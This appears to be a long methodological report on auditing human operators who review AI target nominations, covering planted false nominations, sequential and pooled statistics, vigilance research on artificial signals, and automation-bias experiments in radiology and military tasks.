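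A run without misses gives no information about the correlation r. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* had this problem with children who each had several dental treatments and no bad reactions, so it calculated the upper limit for assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. If three operators catch all 59 plants, about 20 each, and r is 0.1, the catches are equivalent to roughly 20 independent ones. The upper limit on the miss rate is then about 14 per cent instead of 5.

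Results can also cluster by image. If the team shows 40 operators the same image of a pipe lorry, and the pipes happen to be unusually clear, that clarity affects all 40 results. The team learns much more about that image than about lorries in general, so it needs many different plants as well as many operators. A commander who wants the average only for the ten people in one cell, and tests all ten, can ignore the correction for operators, because those ten people are not a sample of a larger group.

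### Scoring individuals by pooling

An individual operator's score is unreliable when it is based on only a few plants. If 40 operators all have a true catch rate of exactly 80 per cent and each receives 20 plants, there is a 73 per cent probability that at least one will score 60 per cent or less through bad luck alone. A commander who looks only at the lowest scores may therefore retrain an operator who is as good as the others.

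A hierarchical model reduces this error by combining each operator's results with the group's. It assumes that operators' true catch rates come from one common distribution, and it estimates that distribution's average and spread from all the data. Each operator's estimate then falls between their own score and the group average, and it is closer to the average when they have judged fewer plants.

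Suppose the average is 0.80 and r is 0.1. If the common distribution is a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the model works like adding nine imaginary plants to each operator's record, 7.2 of them caught:

estimated catch rate = (catches + 7.2) / (plants + 9)

Three operators who have each caught 60 per cent of the planted errors would get different estimates: 73 per cent for catching 3 of 5, 66 per cent for 12 of 20 and 61 per cent for 120 of 200. If r were 0.02, as at the airport, the estimate for 12 of 20 would be 74 per cent, because a low score is more likely to be bad luck when operators differ little.

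Pooling also gives more accurate intervals for the group. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, textbook intervals were wrong for small clustered samples even after the usual correction for clustering. But pooling depends on the operators being comparable. If one team reviews parked vehicles in clear weather and another reviews moving ones through cloud, pooling will pull both teams' estimates towards an average that fits neither. It will also overestimate a careless newcomer's catch rate until the newcomer has reviewed enough plants to outweigh the group's good record.

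### When to look at the results

The sample sizes above assume that the team sets the number of plants in advance and checks the results once, at the end, but a commander with a live dashboard will check every week. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains, for automated risk decisions, that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, not when someone stops because a result looks interesting.

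*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) measured how repeated testing affects false alarms by simulating 200 yes-or-no results 10,000 times, with nothing wrong in any of them. An ordinary test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, applied after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 results, raised a false alarm in 16.5 per cent of the simulations. Correcting for clustering does not prevent these extra false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) used an ordinary test that allowed for several answers from each person, checked it after every ten people, and still found a false alarm rate far above 5 per cent.

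The easiest remedy is to fix a few inspection dates and divide the 5 per cent among them, so that with five inspections each uses a 1 per cent threshold. A force that wants to check the results at any time can use a running likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the results so far would be under two different catch rates. Suppose the commander wants an alarm if the catch rate on plants has dropped from 0.90 to 0.80. The ratio starts at 1. Each miss doubles it, because a miss is twice as likely at 0.80 as at 0.90. Each catch multiplies it by 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89. The alarm sounds when the ratio reaches 20.

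As long as the true catch rate is 0.90 or better, the ratio does not tend to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 and sets off the alarm is at most one in twenty, however often anyone checks. The alarm would sound if operators missed the first five plants. If the catch rate is 0.80 from the beginning, the alarm takes roughly 70 to 80 plants on average. In *Bayes with No Shame*, a related test raised false alarms in 3.1 per cent of the simulations.

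In a long programme, this rule would be slow to detect a sudden decline, because months of good work will have shrunk the ratio almost to zero and it must rise from there. The team can restart the ratio every month, but each restart carries a new false-alarm risk of up to 5 per cent.

To estimate a rate instead of testing for a drop, one can use the intervals developed in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018), which stay valid at every point in an unlimited run. Because they allow the results to be checked at any time, they are wider than an ordinary interval at the same sample size.

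### Plants that are easier than real errors

These calculations all concern the catch rate for planted errors, which equals the catch rate for real errors only if both kinds are equally hard to catch.

Suppose operators catch 95 per cent of easy errors, such as a bus labelled as a launcher, and 50 per cent of hard ones, such as a pipe lorry seen from directly above. Easy errors are simpler to make, so the test team makes 80 per cent of its planted errors easy. The catch rate on planted errors is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86. Only 30 per cent of the machine's real errors are easy, so the catch rate on those is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.635. The programme therefore reports that operators miss 14 per cent of errors when they actually miss 36.5 per cent. Planting ten thousand errors would narrow the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate to between 85.3 and 86.7 per cent, making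 the commander more confident in an estimate that is still about 22.5 percentage points too high.

Mills proposed in 1972 that inserting errors into a software program could help estimate how many natural ones remained, according to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010). People who invent errors tend to choose simple ones, and the earlier work that Aurigemma and Panko review reports that the estimates have been good for errors that are easy to find and poor for the rest. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) discarded a standard set of inserted faults as too trivial because the tests already found 60 per cent of them on average, and used harder faults and real ones instead.

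Aurigemma and Panko's experiment used 97 errors that students had made naturally in 44 spreadsheets. Two checking programs raised a useful flag in about 0.5 per cent of opportunities, whereas the best software in an earlier study had caught 84 per cent of inserted errors. The studies tested different programs, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large. Human inspectors found 56 per cent of the natural errors, which is within the range of 50 to 80 per cent that people usually achieve on inserted ones.

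That is somewhat encouraging for planted nominations, which test people. But the human results also depended on the type of error. Inspectors found 69 per cent of slips in carrying out a correct plan but only 48 per cent of errors in the plan itself, and 84 per cent of the natural errors were errors in the plan. A tester who had inserted mostly slips would have overestimated the inspectors' detection rate too.

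The assumption of equal difficulty is also hard to check. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) asks how anyone would know, if they could insert faults into a neural network, that those faults were as hard to detect as the true ones. A targeting force has the same problem, because the real errors it would need for comparison are largely the ones it has not found.

### Reweighting, and what it cannot reach

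If the team knows the mix of real errors, it can correct the estimate without planting more false nominations. It calculates a catch rate for each error type, then averages the rates, weighting each by that type's share of real errors. In the example, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 correct the estimate from 0.86 to 0.635.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of how well oversight corrects the errors of clinical AI, uses this kind of weighting. Its researchers sorted every oversight event into groups and drew a sample of 150 for doctors to rate. They weighted each sampled event by the number of events in its group divided by the number sampled from that group. If a group held 700 events and the sample included 35 of them, each would stand for 20.

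Reweighting reduces precision when the plants are badly distributed. If 246 plants were split in the earlier proportions, only 49 would be hard, but they would carry 70 per cent of the weight. The margin of error on the corrected rate would then be about 10 points instead of 5. Making 207 of the plants hard and 39 easy would bring it back to about 5. A team that expects to reweight should therefore put most of its effort into the plants that are difficult to make.

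The clinical researchers also had a complete list of the events, but nobody has such a list of the machine's real errors. The obvious substitute is the archive of errors that operators have caught, but hard errors are scarce there because operators miss them. In the example, easy errors would make up 45 per cent of the archive, compared with 30 per cent of all real errors. Reweighting with the archive's shares gives a catch rate of 0.70, which is closer to the true rate than 0.86 but still too high.

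A type of error that nobody has thought of is a worse problem, because the team has no plants for it and cannot weight it. For example, a software update might start nominating a new model of irrigation machine as a launcher. Suppose such unforeseen types make up 20 per cent of real errors, and the corrected rate of 0.635 holds for the other 80 per cent. The overall catch rate could be anything from 0.51, if operators catch none of the unforeseen errors, to 0.71, if they catch them all. This range depends on the 20 per cent figure, which the team cannot get from plants. An audit of randomly chosen real nominations might turn up an unforeseen type, because nobody has to imagine the error first.

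### How planting changes what it measures

Planting false nominations also raises their prevalence, the share of all nominations that are false. If 1 per cent of the machine's own nominations are false and 3 per cent of the queue is planted, false nominations make up 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01, or about 4 per cent, of the queue. Operators see false nominations about four times as often as they would without the programme, and about three in four of those are planted.

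| Share of queue that is planted | Total prevalence of false nominations | Share of false nominations that are plants | Nominations needed for 246 plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 9% | 246,000 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 50% | 24,600 |
| 3% | 4.0% | 76% | 8,200 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 92% | 2,460 |

The table assumes that 1 per cent of real nominations are false. A low planting rate barely disturbs the work but takes a very long time to produce a result. Raising the rate shortens the wait, but it changes the operators' job and uses up their attention. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler study a similar trade-off for online workers in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, where each question with a known answer helps to score the worker but takes the place of a useful one.

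If frequent false nominations make operators readier to refuse, a catch rate measured at 4 per cent prevalence may be higher than it would be at 1 per cent, and the false rejection rate would tend to rise too. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, attribute both rates to an ability to tell the cases apart and a threshold for raising an alarm. A common measure of the ability, d′, converts each rate into a distance on the normal curve and subtracts one from the other. An operator with a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false rejection rate of 10 per cent has a d′ of 2.12, as does an operator with rates of 90 and 20 per cent. If planting moves an operator from the first pair of rates to the second, the catch rate rises by ten points but the operator is no better at recognising targets.

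Even d′ may be too simple. In tests with professional screeners, Sterchi and colleagues found that d′ fell when they told people to be quicker to raise an alarm, although ability had not changed. They recommend also reporting a second measure, which allows the evidence to vary more for bags with a threat than for bags without one. If their suggested value for this difference in variation applied to targeting, an operator whose catch rate rose from 80 to 90 per cent with no change in ability would reject about 34 per cent of genuine nominations, up from 10. Nobody has established the right value for targeting. Both measures require the false rejection rate, so a team that plants only false nominations cannot tell whether a higher catch rate reflects better judgement or greater suspicion.

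A force could test whether planting itself changes the catch rate by planting at several rates and comparing the results. This would be slow, because telling a catch rate of 0.80 from one of 0.85 takes about 906 plants at each planting rate. At a planting rate of 1 per cent, that means more than 90,000 nominations. The commander would still have to extrapolate from the results to estimate the catch rate in a queue with no plants.

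### From the catch rate to mistaken approvals

What finally matters is how many approved nominations are false. That share depends on the catch rate on real errors (c), the false rejection rate (f) and the prevalence of false nominations among the machine's own output (v):

false share of approvals = v(1 − c) / [v(1 − c) + (1 − v)(1 − f)]

In the first case of the invented log given at the start, operators approved 10 false nominations and 855 correct ones, so 1.2 per cent of approvals were false. If 200 of the 1,000 nominations had been false instead of 50, and operators had kept the same catch rate and false rejection rate, 5.3 per cent of approvals would have been false. A good catch rate therefore does not guarantee few mistaken attacks when the machine makes many false nominations.

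Of these three inputs, the team can use plants to estimate only c, and only if the plants resemble real errors. It needs seeded launchers or an audit to estimate f, while v depends on the software and the battlefield.

Mills's method can be used to estimate how many false nominations operators approved. If auditors confirm that 40 of the rejected nominations were false, and operators catch 80 per cent of real errors, there were about 50 false nominations in all, and operators approved about 10 of them. The estimate is sensitive to the catch rate. If operators catch 63.5 per cent, there were about 63 false nominations, and operators approved about 23.

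Auditors could also examine approvals directly instead of measuring the catch rate. If they checked 299 randomly chosen approvals and found no errors, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence, by Carter and Woolson's formula, that fewer than 1 per cent of approvals are false. But they would have to establish what each of the 299 objects was, including those that a weapon has since destroyed.

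## Laboratory experiments with planted signals

If planting makes operators more careful, the catch rate measured with plants will be higher than the rate in a queue without them. In a laboratory, unlike in war, the experimenter knows where every signal is and can compare how many signals people find with and without planting. Researchers have made such comparisons since the late 1950s, at first with people watching radar and sonar. They usually call the planted items artificial signals and the items that represent those in the actual job real signals.

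### Radar and sonar watches

During the Second World War, British aircrews hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips on their radar screens the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book, describes the crews as well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist N. H. Mackworth to investigate. *Methods For Mitigating The Vigilance Decrement In An Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task* (Arrabito, Abel and Lam, 2007) describes the test he devised. A pointer moved round a blank dial one step a second, and 12 times in each half-hour it jumped twice the usual distance. People had to report these double jumps for two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly.

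According to the same chapter, people in many later experiments remained just as able to tell a signal from the background but became less willing to report one, so tired eyes explain less of this decline than one might expect. *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* (Reece, 1973) summarises the psychologist C. H. Baker's view that a watcher who misses a signal comes to think signals are rarer than they are, expects the next one less, and so misses more. If Baker was right, extra signals should help simply by keeping expectations up.

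The problem is especially bad for sonar operators. Mackie (1967), in *Human Factor Problems in Anti-Submarine Warfare*, summed up nearly nine years of research for the US Navy. He wrote that targets were rare and that operators on routine watch got almost no feedback on their performance. Arrabito and colleagues add that days or weeks can pass without a target, and that a watch on a ship lasts 8 to 12 hours.

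Garvey, Taylor and Newlin of the US Naval Research Laboratory reported in *The Use of "Artificial Signals" to Enhance Monitoring Performance* (1959) that watchers detected more real signals when the team added indistinguishable artificial ones. In 1960, Baker wrote in favour of adding artificial signals.

The US Army got a different result. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss, Texas. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth, watched 20 red lamps light up in turn around a circle, and had to notice when one failed to light, which happened 12 times an hour. In the 135-minute experiment on false signals, one group also had to respond to 12 extra lights an hour in the centre of the display, another to six such lights an hour, and a third had to switch off six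 loud tones an hour. None of the three groups detected more missing lamps than a group without these extra signals, and all three tended to do slightly worse.

Bergum and Lehr attribute the difference to how closely the artificial signals resembled real ones. Adding artificial signals that nobody can tell from real ones amounts to making real signals more frequent. Their own lights were far brighter than the signals and in a different place, so the trainees in effect had a second task. A targeting force that planted obviously absurd nominations, such as a bus labelled as a launcher, would risk the same outcome, with operators rejecting the buses but being no more likely to catch the pipe lorries.

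Mackie returned to sonar in 1994 with Wylie and Smith, reporting five experiments on injecting artificial targets and giving feedback, the last with trained operators. People detected targets faster, and false alarms rose modestly. This is the closest of the experiments to military work, though the rise in false alarms suggests that the operators had partly become more willing to report targets. Arrabito and colleagues, who were looking for ways to help Canadian sonar crews, counted signal injection among the promising methods, but cautioned that researchers had tried all of these methods in controlled laboratory experiments and that their operational value was still unknown.

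### Forty extra tones an hour

In an experiment published in 1964, Wilkinson varied how closely artificial signals resembled real ones and how much feedback listeners received. The listeners heard a series of short tones against white noise and had to tell tones of 0.5 seconds from tones of 0.37. Each session lasted an hour, according to Reece. Each listener came on five days, for three sessions without artificial signals and two with 40 of them. Some listeners heard artificial signals identical to the real ones and received full feedback, partial feedback or none. Others heard artificial signals of 0.66 seconds, which were easy to recognise as different, and received full feedback.

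Identical artificial signals helped people detect more of the real ones, and so did dissimilar ones. Detection was also better with feedback than without.

The gain from dissimilar signals is harder to interpret, because adding 0.66-second tones does not make real signals more frequent. The extra tones may have kept people alert, or the feedback may have helped. The experiment cannot separate these effects, since everyone who heard dissimilar tones also received full feedback. Feedback may also explain why these listeners improved while the Fort Bliss trainees, who were given bright lights and loud tones, did not.

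Reece notes that listeners also raised more false alarms when there were artificial signals, so some of the gain came from a lower threshold for reporting. In Reece's second experiment, a visual task, real signals appeared at a constant rate while artificial ones became steadily more common. The usual decline over the session disappeared, and people's threshold stayed roughly where it had started. That fits Baker's vicious circle, with the growing supply of artificial signals offsetting people's tendency to expect fewer as the session wore on.

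Reece cites an experiment by Budin in which a small number of dummy signals kept performance stable, but a large number made it decline more steeply.

### Probe trials

Newer research starts from the finding that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners as well as students. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that failed to remove it, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. Wolfe and colleagues tested a remedy that worked, which was to interrupt a search for rare guns and knives with a block of trials in which half the pictures contained a target and people learned whether they had been right.

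Becker and colleagues tested whether such trials also work when scattered through the task, as they are at airports. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among 12 shapes. The other shapes were slightly misdrawn Ls. The T was present in 25 of 250 ordinary trials, and students got no feedback on these. Each student did the task once without extra trials and once with 50. For about half of the students, the extra trials came in a single block, like Wolfe's. For the others, they were probe trials, which were scattered at random and always contained a T. After each probe, a red circle marked the T for three seconds, whether or not the student had found it.

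Both arrangements raised the share of targets that students found in the ordinary trials, by about the same amount. False alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. Students also took longer to declare that a picture had no target, 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. The probes had raised the share of pictures with a target from 10 per cent to 25.

The second experiment tested whether probes showing one kind of target help people find another kind. 160 students searched for either a T or an O among Ls and Qs. Each target appeared in 15 of 150 ordinary trials. The researchers again used 50 probes but varied how many showed each letter. The prevalence figures below are calculated from these numbers.

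| Share of probes showing this letter | Its prevalence with probes added (10% without) | Effect on finding it in ordinary trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | No gain |
| 20% | 12.5% | Small gain, at the edge of statistical significance |
| 50% | 20% | Clear gain |
| 80% | 27.5% | Clear gain |
| 100% | 32.5% | Largest gain |

Students whose probes were all Ts got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os, even though they spent longer on pictures without a target and so were searching harder in some sense.

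In the third experiment, the researchers used an eye tracker while 32 students searched 24 shapes on a screen for both letters. Four-fifths of the probes showed the same letter. Probes raised the detection rate from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent. Misses in which the student never looked at the target fell from 17.8 to 12.5 per cent of the pictures that contained one, which accounts for about 70 per cent of the improvement. The change in misses in which the student looked straight at the target but failed to recognise it could be due to chance. In pictures without a target, students looked at about as many shapes as before, between 16 and 17, but in a different order. If most probes had shown an O, they looked at the Qs first.

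In the fourth experiment, 38 of the 81 students received no feedback, so the probes looked to them like any other trial. Across all students, the detection rate rose from 68.7 per cent without probes to 74.4 per cent with them. It rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent for the letter used in most of the probes, and from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent for the other letter, an increase that could be due to chance. The gain from probes did not differ detectably between students with and without feedback, so Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making a target seem more common.

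They also report that the feedback group found 75.1 per cent of targets overall, against 68.0 per cent for the other group. This is weaker evidence for feedback than it looks, because the figures average sessions with and without probes. Nobody got feedback in the sessions without probes, so the two groups may simply have differed in skill. Feedback may have helped with the rarely probed letter, but the evidence for this depends on a lenient one-sided test. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect of feedback.

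### Prevalence, feedback and being watched

Feedback improved detection in Wilkinson's experiment, but Becker's students gained about as much from probes without feedback as with it. One possible reason is that a planted signal can change people's expectations only if they notice it. Students without feedback missed roughly 30 per cent of the probes, and feedback would help more in a task where people miss more of them. Becker and colleagues recommend feedback partly because it guarantees that people see every probe.

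The tasks also differ in what makes people miss a signal. Becker's students had to answer every trial and could take as long as they liked, so they were most likely to miss a signal by giving up too early or looking in the wrong place. Wilkinson's listeners heard each tone only once and had to judge its length against tones they had already heard. Feedback could teach them to tell the lengths apart, or keep them interested through a dull hour.

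The Fort Bliss experiments suggest that interest, or fear, considerably improves detection. In one of them, Bergum and Lehr gave trainees a green light for each signal they caught and a red one for each they missed. Detection was slightly better than without the lights, but the difference could have been due to chance. In another, a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant visited each booth about four times in 135 minutes and pointed out any signal the trainee missed during the visit. Those trainees did far better than the unsupervised ones. The lights gave more complete information than the visits did, so the improvement presumably came from having a superior present.

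A planting programme whose results go to a commander is also a form of supervision. Operators may work harder from the day it is announced, before they see any planted nominations. Cutting the planting rate from 3 per cent of the queue to 0.1 per cent would keep the prevalence of false nominations close to normal but might do little to reduce this extra effort.

A planting programme can give operators feedback on the planted nominations, but they usually get none on the machine's own. Arrabito and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiener in which more feedback led to more detections, but partial feedback produced more false alarms than either full feedback or none. If something similar happens in targeting, operators who get feedback only on planted false nominations may reject more genuine ones.

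### What a catch rate under planting describes

In these experiments, planting signals often improved the performance it would be used to measure. In Becker's fourth experiment, students found 78.9 per cent of the frequently probed letters in ordinary trials while the probes continued, and 70.5 per cent without probes. A manager could have reported the first figure accurately while the probes continued, but if the manager had stopped them and kept quoting it, it could have been about 8 percentage points too high.

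The accuracy of a catch rate therefore depends on how long planting lasts. If a force permanently plants nominations in every shift, the improvement is a benefit, and the rate reflects how the operation normally runs. If it plants them only for a two-week audit, the rate can be badly misleading, because operators are unusually careful during those weeks. A rate measured in one command may also be too high for another that does no planting, even if the operators are equally good.

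Becker's second experiment points to a subtler error, in which operators improve mainly at catching the kind of mistake that is planted, so the programme overstates how often they catch mistakes overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software nominates pipe lorries and irrigation machines as launchers equally often, and that operators catch 60 per cent of each. The test team plants only lorries. After some months, operators have learned to look for pipes and catch 75 per cent of the lorries, but still 60 per cent of the irrigation machines. The programme reports 75 per cent, while the true rate is 67.5. Before planting began, the rate for lorries alone would have matched the overall rate. Varying the kinds of error in the library would spread the benefit more evenly, but only over the kinds that the team has thought of. Wolfe's experiment offers some encouragement, because the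 guns and knives in the feedback block were not the same examples as those in the main task, so plants may need to resemble real errors but not copy them.

Measuring operators before, during and after a period of planting won't show how large the effect is either. Reece describes experiments by Colquhoun and Baddeley, who gave people a preliminary test in which either 18 or 2 per cent of events were signals. The 18 per cent group detected more signals in the main session, whatever the signal frequency in that session. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, several other experiments found the same carry-over. An operator who has just finished a month of planting may therefore still detect more than usual.

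Performance can also fall below its starting point once an incentive ends. Bergum and Lehr paid one group of trainees 20 cents for each signal they detected and took back 20 cents for each they missed. The money helped for the first 20 minutes of an hour-long session. In the next session, without payment, these trainees started level with a group that had never been paid and then did worse. It is unknown whether ending a planting programme would have a similar effect, but a force that ends one should not assume that operators will return to their earlier performance.

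A better comparison would randomly assign some teams to queues with planted false nominations and others to queues without them. Independent analysts would then audit the same number of real nominations from each type of queue. The audit would be expensive, but it is essential because plants cannot be used to measure how often operators catch errors in the plant-free queues.

Using recorded feeds makes the problem somewhat easier. The test team doesn't have to disclose each plant immediately, so it can hold the results until the end and prevent feedback from improving performance during the test. Wilkinson's results suggest that this would remove part of the distortion, but it would not remove the effect of operators knowing that they are being scored.

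### Timing between plants

People also learn when to expect a signal. In an experiment by McGrath and Harabedian that Reece describes, people watched a light for increases in brightness and listened to a tone for increases in volume, with gaps of 9 to 300 seconds between signals. When gaps of all lengths were equally common, people performed worst just after a signal and improved as time passed. When nearly half of the gaps were shorter than a minute, they performed best just after a signal and then got worse.

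An operator who has just rejected a plant might likewise relax, assuming the next one is some way off. If plants make up three-quarters of all false nominations, as in the earlier example with a 3 per cent planting rate, such habits could affect real errors too. The test team should therefore let some plants closely follow others. It can look for the habit by comparing catch rates soon after a plant with those long after one, though a lower catch rate for plants would only suggest a lower rate for real errors.

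A plant must not predict a real signal either. In Baker and O'Hanlon's experiment, a reference display sometimes lit up beside the main one. People were better at catching the first signal after the reference display lit up. But as Reece points out, two signals always followed within 14 events in those groups, so the display may have worked as a warning. In a targeting queue, plants that arrived mostly during busy hours could become a similar cue.

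### Looking for a target and judging one

In all of these experiments, people search for something, whereas a targeting operator judges what the software has already found. The eye-tracking results suggest that this difference matters a great deal. Probes helped Becker's students mainly by drawing their eyes to the right part of the screen, and had no clear effect on their judgement once they were looking at the target. A nomination arrives with a box around the vehicle, so the operator is looking at it from the start and only has to judge it.

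The comparison is somewhat less bleak because checking a nomination can also involve a search. The operator in the lorry example has to notice the open ends of the pipes, or think to open the record that shows a launcher leaving. Planted false nominations might teach operators where to look for such evidence. Becker's third experiment also had 32 students, so it could have missed a small improvement in recognition.

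The drawbacks of extra suspicion are harder to judge from this research. Becker and colleagues recorded so few false alarms that they could not calculate d′, and they suggest repeating the work with harder discriminations. A T is easy to tell from a misdrawn L once a person examines it, but a lorry carrying pipes may look very much like a launcher. When the choice is that difficult, operators who are readier to refuse nominations will probably reject more genuine targets. The sonar and tone experiments, where false alarms did rise, are probably a better guide.

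Boredom may also matter less in targeting than in sonar work. A sonar operator can go for weeks without a target, while a targeting operator in a fast campaign may have hundreds of nominations to review in a shift. Artificial signals that keep a bored sonar operator alert could add to the workload of a targeting operator who is already short of time.

The watchers, listeners and students also had only their own judgement to rely on, whereas an operator who refuses a nomination has to overrule software that is usually right and may display a confidence score of 87 per cent next to the picture.

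## Experiments that gave people deliberately wrong machine advice

Researchers have built software that gives deliberately wrong advice to test how readily people overrule it. These experiments are the closest laboratory match to a planted nomination, because participants accept or refuse a definite proposal that the researchers know is false. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong.

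### False findings on medical scans

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms for signs of breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, there was no such system, and the first ten suggestions were all correct to build credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

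When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 19.8 per cent correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8 per cent and the very experienced 45.5 per cent. The share of wrong suggestions they rejected may be slightly higher than these percentages, since a radiologist could reject the suggested grade and still choose another wrong one. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily swayed by suggestions that overstated the danger, the error most like a false target nomination.

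These figures compare good advice with bad, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, in 20 scans, once with an AI's marks and once without. Some of the marks were false, including one on a harmless funnel-shaped widening.

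Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3 per cent with it. The share fell from 60 to 46.7 per cent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3 per cent among very experienced readers. Each figure is based on only 30 readings, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain.

Even the very experienced readers were suspicious of more than a third of these harmless scans, whether or not the AI had marked them. Some operators will likewise approve planted nominations because they misread a difficult picture, not because they defer to the machine. A force could separate the two causes by showing the same recorded image to other operators without a nomination and asking them what the vehicle is. If they also call the pipe lorry a launcher, the operators need practice at identifying lorries more than they need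 warnings about the software.

A machine can also mislead people by missing something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which radiologists' median detection rate for cancer fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly indicated that nothing was there. They also spent less time on those cases. Planted nominations cannot measure how much operators depend on the machine when it reports no target.

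### Military tasks

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones with 10 or 7 seconds to look at each aircraft. They gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers made each recommendation right or wrong at random and gave none in one round in nine, so participants received an average of between four and five wrong recommendations.

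People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. Those who had got every practice round right changed their answers on an algorithm's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right. The estimated probability of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures combine good and bad advice, so they don't measure how often people caught the machine's errors.

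Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the algorithm gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3 per cent of cases and civilians in 18.2 per cent, after statistical adjustment.

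Catch rates of 92 per cent for cadets and 82 per cent for civilians would be too high, because they count as caught the errors of people who had already misidentified the aircraft and had no reason to switch when the algorithm agreed with them. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent, which is little better than guessing. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally accurate, the catch rates were roughly 69 and 34 per cent. The true rates may be lower still, because the practice rounds had no time limit.

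Military training may explain part of the gap, but the cadets were also volunteers who took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. A high confidence score beside a nomination could have the same effect on an operator, so a test team should plant errors at several confidence levels.

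The Australian experiment by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, comes closer to a decision to attack. In 2024, each of 81 cadets watched 12 short clips and decided whether to shoot a stranger who approached a colleague and then produced a weapon, a camera or a phone. Labels made to look like an AI's output were correct in a third of the clips, wrong in a third and absent from the rest. The cadets were warned in their briefing that labels could be wrong.

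The labels made no significant difference. In clear footage, 54 cadets decided correctly 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the footage was too easy, so they blurred it for the other 27 cadets, who did slightly better with wrong labels (72.2 per cent) than with correct ones (69.4 per cent). With so few decisions of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 8 points in the clear footage or 12 in the blurred.

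The contrast with the mammograms probably has to do with how much people could see for themselves, since anyone can see a rifle but the signs of cancer on a mammogram are subtle. The order of events may also matter, because people in the aircraft test committed to an answer before they saw any advice. A targeting operator receives a nomination with the machine's answer already attached, so in that respect targeting is closer to the mammography experiment, which had much lower catch rates.

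### Time pressure and the effort of refusing

These experiments provide little evidence about the effects of haste. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched their answers about 3 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden. The Australian cadets felt little urgency, and some found the 20-second clips too slow.

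*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affected medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25 per cent. Time pressure did not change that proportion, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate. The 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right, so the catch rate on wrong advice was below 93 per cent, but the exact rate is unknown. The test conditions also did not resemble a shift in which an operator reviews hundreds of nominations.

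The effort needed to reject a suggestion has a clearer effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. If a targeting operator can approve a nomination with one click but must type a reason to reject it, the catch rate will partly measure the software's design. Making rejection easier might then raise the rate more than retraining the operators.

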